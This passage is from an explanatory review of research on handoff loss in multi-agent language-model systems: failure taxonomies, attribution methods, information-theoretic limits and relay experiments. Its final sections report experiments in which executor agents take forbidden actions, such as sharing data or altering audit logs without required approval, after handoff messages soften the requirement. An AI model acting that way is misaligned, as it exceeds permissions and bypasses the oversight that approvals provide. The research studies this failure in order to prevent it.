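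The 0.8% share for withheld information is therefore poor evidence that handoff loss is rare. Annotators could easily spot the phone agent's mistake because the login visibly failed. Nothing visibly fails when the rental brief omits "official sources only". An annotator would probably notice only that the finished table broke the user's condition, and might label the run as disobeying the task specification.

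The label for failing to ask for clarification applies only when an agent has reason to notice a gap. A subagent asked for the rental rules in Lisbon has no particular reason to suspect that the user wanted the rules in force on 1 March 2026. When an agent does overlook an obvious gap, the gap may have been in the user's request rather than in the orchestrator's instructions.

The two verification modes have a different limitation, which is that they can show that an error got through but not where it began. Both can describe a merge in which the orchestrator never compares the rental table with the request, or compares it badly. They would apply whether the briefs omitted the conditions or the subagents ignored them, since a good final check could catch either problem.

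In MAST, mode 2.4 is withholding information, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses 2.4 for agents that settle on different interpretations of the same target. It applies the number to one of three failures it examined, and acknowledges that this failure doesn't fit any single mode cleanly. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence. The paper classes this as inadequate checking, but withholding information would also fit if an earlier agent knew its evidence was thin and didn't say so.

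A later audit of orchestrators' briefs does separate handoff loss from disobedience.

### Changes to prompts and workflows

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. For ChatDev, they rewrote the agents' prompts to specify their roles more clearly, which raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. In a separate test, they changed the workflow so that the agents could return to earlier phases. The run ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the reviews were satisfied, or when the run reached a limit. This change raised the success rate from the original 25.0% to 40.6%.

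They also changed an AG2 system that solves maths problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy from about 85% to about 90%. Splitting the work among agents for solving, coding and verifying made almost no difference with that model.

The ChatDev result suggests that it helps if agents keep working until a responsible agent approves the output, but more rounds of work can fix many kinds of error. ChatDev's agents already had the user's task, so the gain probably doesn't measure how well the change would recover a requirement missing from a brief. ChatDev still failed on more than half of the tasks, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that simple fixes were not enough to make such systems reliable. Later experiments test checks on merged results more directly.

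### Failures in debates between agents

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) catalogues failures in a different kind of system, in which groups of agents debate by exchanging answers, evidence and objections. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks, of which the groups got 3,543 wrong, and built their taxonomy from the 3,211 failures that went beyond one round.

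They used language models to summarise each failed debate and propose labels, and removed redundant labels by hand. Three people also reviewed each of 200 failed debates. The automatic labels matched the agreed human labels with an F1 score of 0.91 for the six broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones. (F1 penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones, and 1 is a perfect score.)

The groups failed to recover from or correct an error in 94.9% of the failed debates, and had problems reaching a decision together in 83.4%. These are shares of runs, so they can't be compared directly with MAST's shares of labelled failures. Pitre and colleagues found that much of the trouble began in the second round, after agents had seen one another's answers. Groups often agreed too early and then ignored evidence or corrections.

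They also labelled 500 successful debates, using a model that wasn't told how each debate had ended. Of these, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. A count of requirements missing from briefs would also need to compare successful and failed runs, since some omissions do no harm, like the colours that Claude Code left out of Willison's search brief.

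The debate results are of little use for estimating how often handoff loss happens. Agents in a debate generally work on the same question, so a group that keeps misreading it usually has a different problem from a subagent that never saw it. Pitre and colleagues also caution that their runs don't fully capture software-development agents, or long tasks in which agents work mainly through files, memory and tools. Coding assistants that delegate do this kind of work.

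### Tracing a failure to one agent and step

Other researchers try to find the message where a run went wrong. This could in principle separate the two failures that MAST's labels combine, because the error would be in the orchestrator's brief if the handoff lost a requirement, and in the subagent's work if the subagent disobeyed one.

Automated methods cannot yet reliably identify the step responsible for a failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Who&When, a benchmark for finding the responsible agent and step. Leading methods picked the right step about 15% of the time in traces of 10 steps, and almost never in traces of nearly 100. The paper's own method, published in September 2026, improved accuracy at finding the step by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods in tests with six language models.

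The method looks for the "decisive error", the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If no single correction would be enough, it looks for the one that would help most. A language model lists possible mistakes and draws a graph of how the steps depend on one another, linking an earlier step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model then uses the graph to choose the most likely decisive error.

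Next, the method tests that choice and the steps connected to it. To test step 5 of a 20-step trace, for example, it replaces steps 1 to 5 with corrected versions, leaves steps 6 to 20 unchanged, simulates the outcome, and compares it with the correct answer. The method estimates the effect of a correction this way instead of rerunning the agents with the corrected message. It also requires the correct answer, which a user who has delegated a research question usually doesn't have.

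Even an accurate method might miscount handoff losses. Wang and colleagues treat missing information as a minor deviation if a later agent could still find it. In their example, an early step loses some information and an agent then makes up content to fill the gap. They consider the made-up content decisive because later agents would find it harder to detect. A method that followed this reasoning could attribute a failure to the subagent's use of the letting agency's guide rather than to the orchestrator's omission of the condition about official sources, even though nobody had told the subagent about it.

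## Theory and experiments on what survives a written handoff

To find out how the agents in a failed run would have done if the subagents had seen the user's request, researchers have to keep the task fixed and change what the receiving agent sees. A catalogue of failed runs doesn't include that comparison. Several experiments from 2026 made it or a similar one, and their results seem at first to conflict. Accuracy more than halved after a single handoff in one experiment, while nearly every fact survived six handoffs in another, although information theory puts the same limit on both.

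### The formal limit

Let R be a requirement, C the orchestrator's context and M the brief. The orchestrator writes the brief from its context, so the requirement can affect the brief only by way of the context:

R → C → M

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, then gives:

I(R; M) ≤ I(R; C)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the brief cannot contain more information about the requirement than the context did, and neither can anything the subagent works out from the brief alone.

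In the rental example, suppose the user was equally likely to want the rules in force on any of four dates. The orchestrator's context identifies the date, which is two bits of information, or two yes-or-no answers. A brief that names the date also carries two bits. A brief that narrows the choice to two dates carries one bit, and a subagent that has to guess between them will be right half the time. "Find the rental rules and fines in Lisbon" carries no information about the date, so the subagent will be right one time in four, however capable its model is.

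In practice, some dates are more likely than others, so a subagent can guess the date when the brief omits it. If nine users in ten wanted today's rules, a subagent that always assumed so would be right nine times in ten, but wrong for every user who had asked for rules from another date.

A subagent can also look up information missing from the brief, but only in a source that contains it. Lisbon's website has the city's rules but not the date this user had in mind. To recover the date, the subagent would need to open a file that contains the request or ask someone who has read it.

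*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a similar limit for networks of agents. The network's final decision cannot, on average, beat that of an ideal decision-maker who sees all the original evidence at once, however the agents divide the work and whatever messages they exchange. The proof assumes that messages never travel in a loop, that the network and the ideal decision-maker have the same outside evidence, and that any randomness in the agents' behaviour carries no extra information about the right answer. Several further results in the paper also assume that all the agents start from the same evidence and gather no more along the way, which doesn't fit a research subagent that searches the web.

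The theorem assumes an ideal decision-maker, which never loses track of a detail in a long conversation. Real models do lose track of details, which is one of the main reasons developers delegate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a real agent with the full conversation will always do better than one with a good brief.

Ao and colleagues also work out how much a message costs. If an agent answers with probabilities and receives a standard penalty called log loss, the expected cost of relying on the message is exactly I(R; C | M), the information about the requirement that the context has and the message lacks. For the four dates, this is two bits for the one-line brief and one bit for the brief that narrows the choice to two. Along a chain of messages M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, where M₀ is the original context, the costs add up:

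total loss = I(R; M₀ | M₁) + I(R; M₁ | M₂) + …

No term can be negative, so a later message cannot recover information that an earlier one lost. But a term is zero if the handoff keeps everything relevant, so a long chain is not necessarily worse than a short one, and counting the handoffs is a poor way to judge a system.

The same reasoning applies to checking. An agent that rereads a message may notice that it misused the message, but it gains no new information. A test or an outside source can provide some. A reviewer who has only the brief and the finished work can therefore only guess at requirements the brief left out.

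Ao and colleagues illustrated the value of a second source with 200 multiple-choice questions about fictional entities. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini got 24.3% right, about what guessing would give. With a tool that looked up the entities, it got 82.7%. On ordinary exam questions, access to Wikipedia did not help, presumably because the model's training had already supplied most of the necessary information.

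A revised version of the paper considers a coordinator that can go back to the original records before it completes a plan. A short message can then help either by settling the matter at once or by identifying what the coordinator still needs to read. Messages designed only to settle as many cases as possible at once can make the remaining cases take much more work to finish. A brief that mentioned "four conditions, listed in the project file" would direct a subagent to what it still needed to read, provided that it could open the file.

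### A collapse from 90.7% to 22.5%

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, contains an experiment that other researchers have cited as evidence of how badly delegation can go. Ao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions on many subjects. In one setup, a single agent saw the question and answered it. In the other, several agents worked in a line, where the first saw the question and each of the others saw only the message from the agent before it.

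| Agents in the line | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

With o4-mini, a reasoning model, accuracy fell from 89.9% for a single agent to 37.0% for three agents in a line. Five agents did no better than the 25% expected from random guessing.

Most of the loss happened at the first handoff. Adding a second agent lowered accuracy by 49.5 percentage points, while adding a third had no measurable effect. The prompts may explain why. In the three-agent version, the researchers told the first agent to describe in two or three paragraphs what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant, but not to answer it. They did not tell it to pass on the question or the four options, even though the second agent had to reason through those options and the third had to answer with a letter.

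Suppose a question asks which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, and the first agent writes that the question is about the composition of air. A later agent can easily work out that the answer is nitrogen, but if no message included the answer options, it cannot know whether nitrogen was B or C. The 22.5% figure is good evidence that a chain of agents fails when the first agent doesn't pass on a necessary piece of the task, but it doesn't show much about how a chain performs when the first agent tries to write a complete brief.

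Ao and colleagues also tried a more structured message, in which the first agent sent only its estimated probabilities for A, B, C and D. On a subset of 50 questions, three agents got 75.2% right this way and 58.1% with ordinary prose. They attribute the improvement to the message format, but the first agent had to work out the answer to estimate the probabilities, so the later agents mostly had to pass its answer along. An orchestrator that delegates a search for Lisbon's rules, however, doesn't yet have an answer to send.

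### How small losses compound

The earlier calculation for the rental briefs used a one-in-ten chance of omission, but losses also add up with a more careful sender. Suppose a request has ten requirements, and each survives a handoff with probability 0.98. If the losses are independent, the probability that all ten survive is:

- one handoff: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82
- two handoffs: 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

An orchestrator that passes on any single requirement 98% of the time would lose at least one of ten requirements in almost a fifth of its briefs. If a subagent then delegated the work again with the same reliability, a third of the runs would be missing at least one requirement.

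The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that conditions survive independently. An orchestrator may well keep or drop related conditions together, for example by skipping the paragraph that contained them all. If all ten always survive or disappear together, they all survive one handoff 98% of the time and two handoffs 96% of the time. If no handoff ever loses more than one, the figures are 80% and 64%. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for a given average survival rate. Real systems probably do somewhat better than 82% and 67% if the 98% figure is right, but that figure is only an illustration.

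The model also treats every handoff alike and every requirement as equally easy to pass on. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more flexible model for a related problem, how errors build up over a series of tool calls. Each step can depend on earlier ones, whose influence shrinks by a constant factor at every step. If the factor were one half, a mistake would have half its influence one step later and a quarter two steps later. This allows errors to cluster, which the simple calculation rules out. However, the tool-call model still has to be fitted to handoffs before it can predict how many requirements a brief will lose.

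### The Decomposition Tax

The Ao experiment changed two things at once: the chains had more agents, and most of those agents couldn't see the question. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two. It tested pipelines, which are fixed sequences of language-model calls with a set instruction for each stage, on mathematics problems. In the main pipeline, the first of four stages lists the numbers in the problem and what must be found. Another stage turns the list into expressions to calculate, and the last gives the answer.

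They ran each pipeline in two versions. In the strict version, every stage after the first saw only the output of the stage before it. In the full version, every stage also saw the original problem. The model, the number of stages, the instructions and the limit on output length stayed the same. The researchers call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax:

tax = accuracy (full) − accuracy (strict)

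The full version is a form of re-grounding, so the tax measures how much accuracy re-grounding restores. Bu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. Each test used 200 problems from either GSM-Hard, a harder version of a set of school word problems, or MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

The largest tax in the main comparison was 40.5 points, for Google's Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict version and 55.5% in the full version. Of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline, 17 clearly had a tax on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard. The newer Gemma 4 12B solved 45.0% in the strict version but had a tax of 37.0 points, so a better model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

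Even with re-grounding, the pipeline performed worse than a single call. Gemma 3 12B solved 79.5% of the MATH-500 problems in a single call. In tests where a single call clearly beat the strict pipeline, re-grounding typically recovered 63% of the gap.

The full version gave the models more text as well as more information, so the added length itself might have helped. To check, the researchers ran a placebo on GSM-Hard, replacing all but at most one of the problem's words with blanks. This added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did. Accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points on the three models tested, so text without the content did not help. The researchers ran no placebo on MATH-500, where the tax was largest, and did not test how a strict pipeline would perform with the same number of extra tokens for its own reasoning.

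Giving the stages part of the problem helped surprisingly little. With half of the words visible, the three models recovered almost none of the tax, though Bu and colleagues had predicted at least 30%. With three quarters visible, the models recovered between 15% and 40%. A mathematics problem is an extreme case, since one missing number can make it impossible to solve, whereas a table of rental rules with one condition missing may still be of some use.

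### What the sender is told to keep

In a further experiment, Bu and colleagues changed only the instruction to one stage of a three-stage pipeline. One version asked for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The other asked for the same and added "every relationship stated between them". They also varied whether the stage wrote a list or prose. Gemma 3 12B paid the following tax on MATH-500, in percentage points:

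| What the stage keeps | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

An invented problem shows what can be lost without the extra words. Ana has twice as many stamps as Ben, they have 36 together, and the question is how many Ana has. A stage that lists the quantities might write "36 stamps in total; find Ana's number". This is accurate, but the problem can't be solved without "twice as many". A model asked for quantities may leave that out because it is a relationship.

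When the output was a list, the added clause reduced the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. A smaller tax means the later stages had less need to see the problem again, but it doesn't by itself show how many more problems the pipeline solved.

The size of the effect also depends on the mathematical wording. When the researchers rewrote the three-stage pipeline without mathematical vocabulary, most of the tax on the shorter list instruction disappeared. Some of the 36.5 points may therefore come from models taking "numerical quantities" literally. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tax on a four-stage pipeline remained after similar rewording on four of five models.

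A brief that names a city and a topic resembles the list of quantities. "Rules and fines in Lisbon" covers what the subagent has to find, but not how the findings must relate to the date, currency and type of source the user specified. This is only an analogy, but it suggests one reason a brief can look complete to the agent that wrote it.

### Where re-grounding helps

Bu and colleagues tested whether a system that can show the original problem to only one later stage should show it to the earliest one. That seems the natural choice because everything after that stage depends on its output. In their pipeline, the first stage restated the problem fully and the second condensed it, so the third received an incomplete message.

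Showing the original problem to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models on both benchmarks. With Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, showing it to every stage gained 25.0 points, showing it to the third stage alone gained 23.5, and showing it to the second alone lost 2.5. Showing it to the second stage alone was slightly worse than no repair for all seven models on MATH-500, but for only three on GSM-Hard.

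The earlier repair didn't help because the second stage still had to condense its message to the third, whatever it had learned from the original problem. It is less clear why the repair did harm. In a second pipeline, where the loss came before both of the re-grounded stages, neither choice of stage was consistently better.

In the delegation cycle, the orchestrator writes the brief and the subagent works from it. The orchestrator normally has the request already, so reminding it of the request would be like re-grounding the second stage. The reminder may not help if the orchestrator then writes the same short brief. Showing the request to the subagent would be like re-grounding the third stage.

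Bu and colleagues wrote down many of their predictions before running the tests, and one of the most important was wrong. They expected a condensed message to reduce performance at a stage that had to produce a calculation immediately, without reasoning. They thought a stage that could reason step by step would reconstruct the missing information and perform just as well as it would with the full message.

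They tested this rule on new pipelines, after fixing the predictions and the criteria for judging them. In one pipeline, two stages received the same kind of condensed list, but only the later stage was free to reason. The later stage had the larger tax on all four models. For Gemma 3 12B, the tax was 46.0 points for the stage that could reason and 9.0 for the one that couldn't. Of the four predictions that could decide whether the rule held, three failed and the fourth could not be scored, so the researchers counted the rule as refuted.

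The result fits the data-processing argument, since more reasoning cannot restore a fact that never arrived. Bu and colleagues suggest that the damage appears in whichever stage does most of the work. They can't be sure, because in this test that stage was also the one that could reason freely. Builders can't reliably predict where the damage will appear by reading the prompts. The researchers found it by re-grounding one stage at a time.

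The study's comparisons are careful, but they cover a narrow range of systems. The stages run in a fixed order, with no orchestrator deciding what to delegate and no merging of parallel results. The models are small by current standards. Both main benchmarks are mathematical, and the tax was smaller in all four comparisons on the only other task the researchers could measure cleanly, which involved the last letters of words. They also cite a 2023 study of question answering in which isolating the sub-questions from one another lowered the score by only 3.8 points, although that study changed the number of calls at the same time.

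A mathematics problem is also unusually easy to re-ground in the original request, because one short message contains the whole task. Copying that message would therefore not raise Yan's objection that requirements often build up over a long conversation.

### Twelve facts through six handoffs

In the preprint *Faithful, Not Corrective* (July 2026), Zeng tested how much of a message is left after several agents have rewritten it. Each test started with a short handoff document that contained twelve facts about a software migration, a technical incident or a delivery operation. The facts in the software documents, for example, several of which were requirements, included a ticket's owner and reviewer, a deadline, a budget, the order of some steps, limits on when the team could deploy, and a ban on one kind of rollback.

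The first agent read the document and wrote it out again. The second saw only the first agent's version and did the same, and so on through six agents. Zeng compared five formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes exactly as written
- JSON, a structured text format, with six fixed fields that included one for constraints and one for prohibitions
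- triples, in which each line has a subject, a relation and an object
- key-value lines, in which each line has a label and a value

After each handoff, a strong model read the message and answered twelve questions about it, and a program compared its answers with the facts used to generate the document.

When DeepSeek V4 Flash, a strong model, relayed the messages, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs in every format. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, between 61% and 82% survived. The small model lost these facts even though it nearly always produced valid JSON.

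These figures are averages over facts, but a user needs every fact to survive. If losses were independent, a message that kept each fact with probability 0.973 would keep all twelve about 72% of the time (0.973 to the power of 12). At 0.817, the small model's best result, it would keep all twelve about 9% of the time. The figures also combine every kind of fact, so they don't show whether prohibitions survived better or worse than names.

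### First encoding and later drift

Facts went missing in two ways. Some disappeared when the first agent converted the document into the required format, and others dropped out gradually as later agents rewrote the message. Zeng also checked for the exact wording of each fact, without using a model as judge, and this measure shows the difference clearly for the small model:

| Format | Facts present after one handoff | After six | Lost in between, in points |
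|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with the exact-copy instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

The small model lost a lot of information when it first wrote the message as JSON, but most of what got through survived later handoffs. Free prose was easier to write at first but then drifted. Zeng attributes JSON's stability to each fact having a fixed place in the message, where the next agent can find it and put it back. Structure alone doesn't seem to be enough, because triples are also structured and drifted the most. Zeng tested only one format with fixed fields, so the benefit might also come from the model's familiarity with JSON.

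A check for exact wording can miss errors that keep the words but change how they relate to each other. For example, a message might still contain a person's name and the word "reviewer" after the name has moved to a different role. The small model sometimes made this kind of error, which is probably why it scored slightly lower on the questions than on exact wording in three of the formats. A text search could miss an altered requirement in a brief for the same reason.

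An orchestrator usually briefs a subagent in a single handoff, so the information lost when the brief is first written matters most. At this step, the instruction to copy exactly did best with the small model. With the strong model, it kept every fact through all six handoffs and used about a quarter fewer tokens than JSON. Drift over successive handoffs matters more when subagents delegate to other subagents, but even then JSON did not overtake the exact-copy instruction within six handoffs.

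Agents in real systems do other work besides rewriting messages, so Zeng also had the strong model analyse at every step which item was most urgent and why. The messages grew by 24% to 53%, but the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points. Zeng didn't repeat this with the small model, which had more room to get worse.

### Errors that persist

In another test, Zeng had a program replace the owner's name with a different but plausible one after the third handoff. The small model then relayed the message three more times. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name did in unaltered copies of the same chains (86% to 100%).

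No agent could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the message showed who the owner was. Agents would often be unable to correct a softened requirement for the same reason, and relaying the message more faithfully would only make the wrong version more likely to arrive intact.

The mistake did not noticeably damage the other eleven facts. For free prose, though, the data are too imprecise to rule out a loss of up to 13 points. Zeng notes that a name is a fairly isolated fact. A wrong deadline might do more harm, since an agent might adjust other dates to fit it.

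The preprint has a single author and relies mainly on two relay models, which differ in much more than size. Zeng generated the documents from templates, so they are denser and tidier than most users' requests. The strong relay was also the grader, but the check for exact wording and an incomplete repeat with a second strong model showed similar patterns, so grader bias is less likely to explain the main result.

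### Copying and selecting

Zeng found almost no loss over six handoffs, while Ao and colleagues found a collapse after one. The agents had different tasks. Zeng told every relay to reissue the complete document, whereas Ao and colleagues told the first agent to analyse a question, and a good analysis need not contain the question. The strength of the models doesn't explain the different results, because GPT-4.1 mini could surely have copied out a multiple-choice question.

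Zeng interprets the difference in the same way, and concludes that a chain collapses only if its agents have to transform the content or the relay model is weak. Bu and colleagues had a similar problem with MMLU. Their condensing stage discarded the answer options, so the final stage could not identify the correct letter, and they left that benchmark out of their results. Ao and colleagues' chains probably had much the same problem.

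An orchestrator has to decide which parts of a long conversation the Lisbon subagent needs and turn them into instructions, which is closer to selecting than to copying. Leaving things out is often correct, as with the colours that Claude Code omitted from Willison's search brief, but a relay test would have counted that omission as a loss. Subagents also don't always follow requirements that arrive intact.

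The results still suggest that an orchestrator could do both jobs in a handoff, selecting the material for each subtask but copying the user's conditions word for word. Bu and colleagues' clause about relationships and Zeng's instruction about exact copying each move the sender partway toward this with a single sentence, and both reduced the loss.

Neither study tested the two jobs against each other with the same models and material. They also measured different outcomes, since Zeng counted the facts left in a message while Bu and colleagues counted correct answers. In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed the sequence of stages and wrote the instructions for each stage. An orchestrator in a real product writes its own briefs, and it may not have been told whether it must copy a particular condition or may leave it out.

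## Experiments in which a requirement is passed on but stops binding

A handoff can pass on a requirement in weaker wording that no longer binds the subagent. If "official sources only" becomes "official where possible", a subagent can use a letting agency's guide and still follow its brief. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using requirements that forbid an action until a condition is met, such as someone approving it.

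### A missing approval that becomes a formality

In their main example, a user wants to send a redacted summary about a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review before anyone shares the summary externally, and nobody has approved it yet. Three separate model calls handle the request:

1. A reviewer, which sees the full record, correctly finds that the approval is missing and that this blocks the sending.
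2. A generator writes the handoff message. It describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards, which should not hold up the deadline.
3. An executor, which sees the message but not the full policy or the approval record, acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

Nobody granted the approval between the first and third steps. The message still mentions the approval, so a keyword search would find it, but the executor no longer has a reason to wait. Sun and colleagues call a requirement "operationally preserved" only if it keeps its role in deciding what the next agent may do.

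The reviewer had correctly found the problem in every analysed run, so a weakened message meant that the requirement was lost in the handoff, not that the system never had it.

### Four parts and two measurements

Sun and colleagues describe a blocking requirement in four parts:

- Stop status: the action must wait.
- Prerequisite: what has to happen first, here the security approval.
- Responsible authority: who can resolve the matter.
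- Permitted fallback: what the agent may do in the meantime, here request the approval.

Some of the rental conditions would fit this form. "Official sources only" could become "Do not report a fine as confirmed (stop status) until you have found it on an official page (prerequisite). Only the user can waive this (authority). Otherwise, mark the entry as unconfirmed (fallback)." "Official where possible" keeps only a weaker version of the prerequisite and omits the other three parts.

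The researchers scored the message and the action separately. They counted a message as weakened if it turned the requirement into a caveat, postponed it, or left out parts the executor needed. They counted an action as forbidden if the original record prohibited it, regardless of the message.

They also told the executor to treat the message as authoritative, to choose a safe fallback if the message contained an explicit blocker, and not to stop for a mere caveat. This instruction affects how to interpret several of the results.

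### What weakened the requirement

The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six configurations of five models, with one model tested both with and without extended reasoning. The tasks were invented office requests, such as exporting customer data, changing audit logs or using an exception to a policy. For each task, the researchers kept the permissions fixed and varied how the generator wrote the handoff message.

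| Condition | What happened in the handoff | Messages weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transmission | The message carried the complete requirement | 0% | 0% |
| Precedent substitution | A similar earlier case stood in for current approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Plan assimilation | A plan or deadline came first, and the requirement became a change to work already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
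| Repeated low-risk framing | Earlier stages repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Ownership deferral | The unresolved approval passed to the next agent as an optional check, with nobody named as responsible | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression | The message went through several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The 0% for weakened messages under direct transmission follows from the design, because the researchers supplied the full requirement. The 0% for forbidden actions is an experimental finding, as executors that received a clear blocker never violated it.

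In one case of plan assimilation, the message implied that redacting the vendor summary was enough to prepare it for sharing, although the approval was still missing. In a case of compression, the message left out that an approval for one ticket was not transferable, so the approval carried over to a copy of the ticket. Both messages would look sensible to someone who hadn't read the original record.

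The 97.2% of multihop messages labeled "weakened" include some that simply omitted the requirement. In 73.6% of the multihop messages, the prerequisite itself was gone, much like in the condensed messages in Bu and colleagues' pipelines. The low-risk condition is better evidence that a requirement can stay visible but stop binding. In that condition, 76.4% of messages were weaker than the original but only 37.5% had lost the prerequisite, so at least 38.9% kept it without making it binding. The same subtraction gives at least 25% for plan assimilation.

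Softer wording might matter because models may be less likely to read it as an obligation. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that language models overwhelmingly classified sentences with "must" or "have to" as obligations, even in a dataset where no obligation was expected. They were significantly less likely to do so when the same sentences used "recommend", "suggest" or "consider". The test measured how models judge sentences, not what agents do after reading them.

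Weakening more messages did not always lead to more forbidden actions. Multihop compression weakened more messages than ownership deferral but produced about half as many forbidden actions. When compression kept the messages' fields in place, 27.8% of messages were still weaker than the original, but no executor took a forbidden action.

The permitted fallback may explain part of this. The version that kept the fields lost the fallback in only 2.8% of messages. In another condition, half the messages were weaker but none had lost the fallback, and executors took forbidden actions in 1.4% of runs. Executors seem less likely to take a forbidden action when the message tells them what they may do instead, even if it no longer makes the prohibition clear. However, this pattern comes from only a few conditions, and multihop compression fits it less well than the others.

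### Repairing the message or checking permission

Sun and colleagues then took 64 messages from the unrepaired runs, nearly all of them weakened, and tested different versions of each. In some versions they restored parts of the requirement, and in others they left the message alone and changed what they told the executor. They ran each message through two executor setups, which gave 128 runs for every version.

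| Version | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four parts restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except authority | 92.2% | 0% |
| All except fallback | 91.4% | 0% |
| Message unchanged, executor told to check for visible authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |

Leaving out the stop status did the most harm. It was the only omission that led to forbidden actions, and it cut recognition by more than half. This result may understate the effect, because the researchers still inserted a statement naming the forbidden action.

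A related test restored one part at a time, using newly written messages for the same tasks. With nothing restored, executors took forbidden actions in 81.2% of runs. The rate fell to 0% with only the stop status restored, 10.9% with only the fallback, and 21.9% with only the authority. With only the prerequisite restored, executors were told that an approval was missing but not told to stop, and the rate was still 73.4%.

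This result is the paper's clearest demonstration that a requirement can be mentioned without being preserved. But it is partly due to the executor's instructions, which were to stop for explicit blockers and not for caveats. A stop label counts as an explicit blocker, while a bare statement that approval is missing may not. An executor with more cautious instructions would probably have responded to the missing approval more often.

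The repairs changed the message's status fields as well as its wording. When they restored the fallback, they also replaced the recommended action with it, so some executors may simply have followed the new recommendation.

The authorization check reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the messages were still weakened because the check did not change them. A stricter instruction, a simulated permission lookup and an instruction to request human approval each reduced forbidden actions to 0%. In all of these versions, the executor also saw a list of possible fallbacks, so the check may not account for the whole reduction.

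An evaluator who looked only at the final action would conclude that the system with the check had no handoff problem. The damage to the message would matter again as soon as another agent used it without the check. Similarly, a subagent working on the rental table might be told to use "official sources where possible" and find the city's own page on the first search. The table would then satisfy the user even though the brief had weakened the condition.

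In a real system, restoring the four parts requires an agent or program that still has the original requirement, as with re-grounding. To check permission, the executor needs somewhere to look or someone to ask. A permission check also doesn't help with requirements that have nothing to do with permission. For example, no authority can tell the Lisbon subagent that the user wants the fines in euros unless that authority has seen the request.

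Uncertainty can disappear from a handoff in a similar way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents usually pass on a decision without saying how sure they were of it, so a near-tie between several options can look the same as a confident choice. The Lisbon report has this problem because it didn't mention that one of its fines appeared in only one source.

### How far the results carry

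Sun and colleagues show that these handoffs can weaken a requirement, but not how often this happens in real products. They designed most of the conditions to cause weakening, for example by adding deadlines or apparent agreement. The tasks were also synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. An agent working in a company might discover a new approval halfway through a task, or find that the policy is ambiguous.

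A separate test of summaries comes closer to ordinary use. With a light summary, 25.0% of messages were weaker than the original and no executor took a forbidden action. With a "normal handoff", which simulated two rounds of summarising, all the messages were weaker and 54.2% of executors took a forbidden action. Neither version included the pressure to deliver found in the more aggressive versions, where the rate of forbidden actions reached about 80%. The light summary and the normal handoff differed in both format and number of rounds, so the results don't show which change caused the harm. The paper describes its prompts but doesn't print them, so it is hard to judge how closely the normal handoff resembles ordinary use.

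In some of the multi-step handoffs, the model wrote all the intermediate stages and the final message in a single response, and only the review and the execution were separate calls. A model that invents the intermediate stages may not behave like several agents that each receive a message and write the next one. The researchers also built the review, handoff and execution steps in two common agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, and found similar weakening. Ownership deferral weakened six of eight messages in AutoGen and five of eight in LangGraph. These samples are too small to give precise rates.

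The scoring is also a concern because it relied partly on the generator's own labels for its message. As a check, five language models judged 240 messages without knowing which condition each came from. They found weakening in 1.6% of the messages that should have preserved the requirement and 90.5% of those that should not have. Their majority verdict matched the original scoring in 93% of cases on whether the requirement still restricted action, but in only 65% on the responsible authority. The overall distinction between preserved and weakened requirements therefore looks sound, but the figures for lost authority are less reliable. Because all five judges were models, the check doesn't show that people would make the same judgments.

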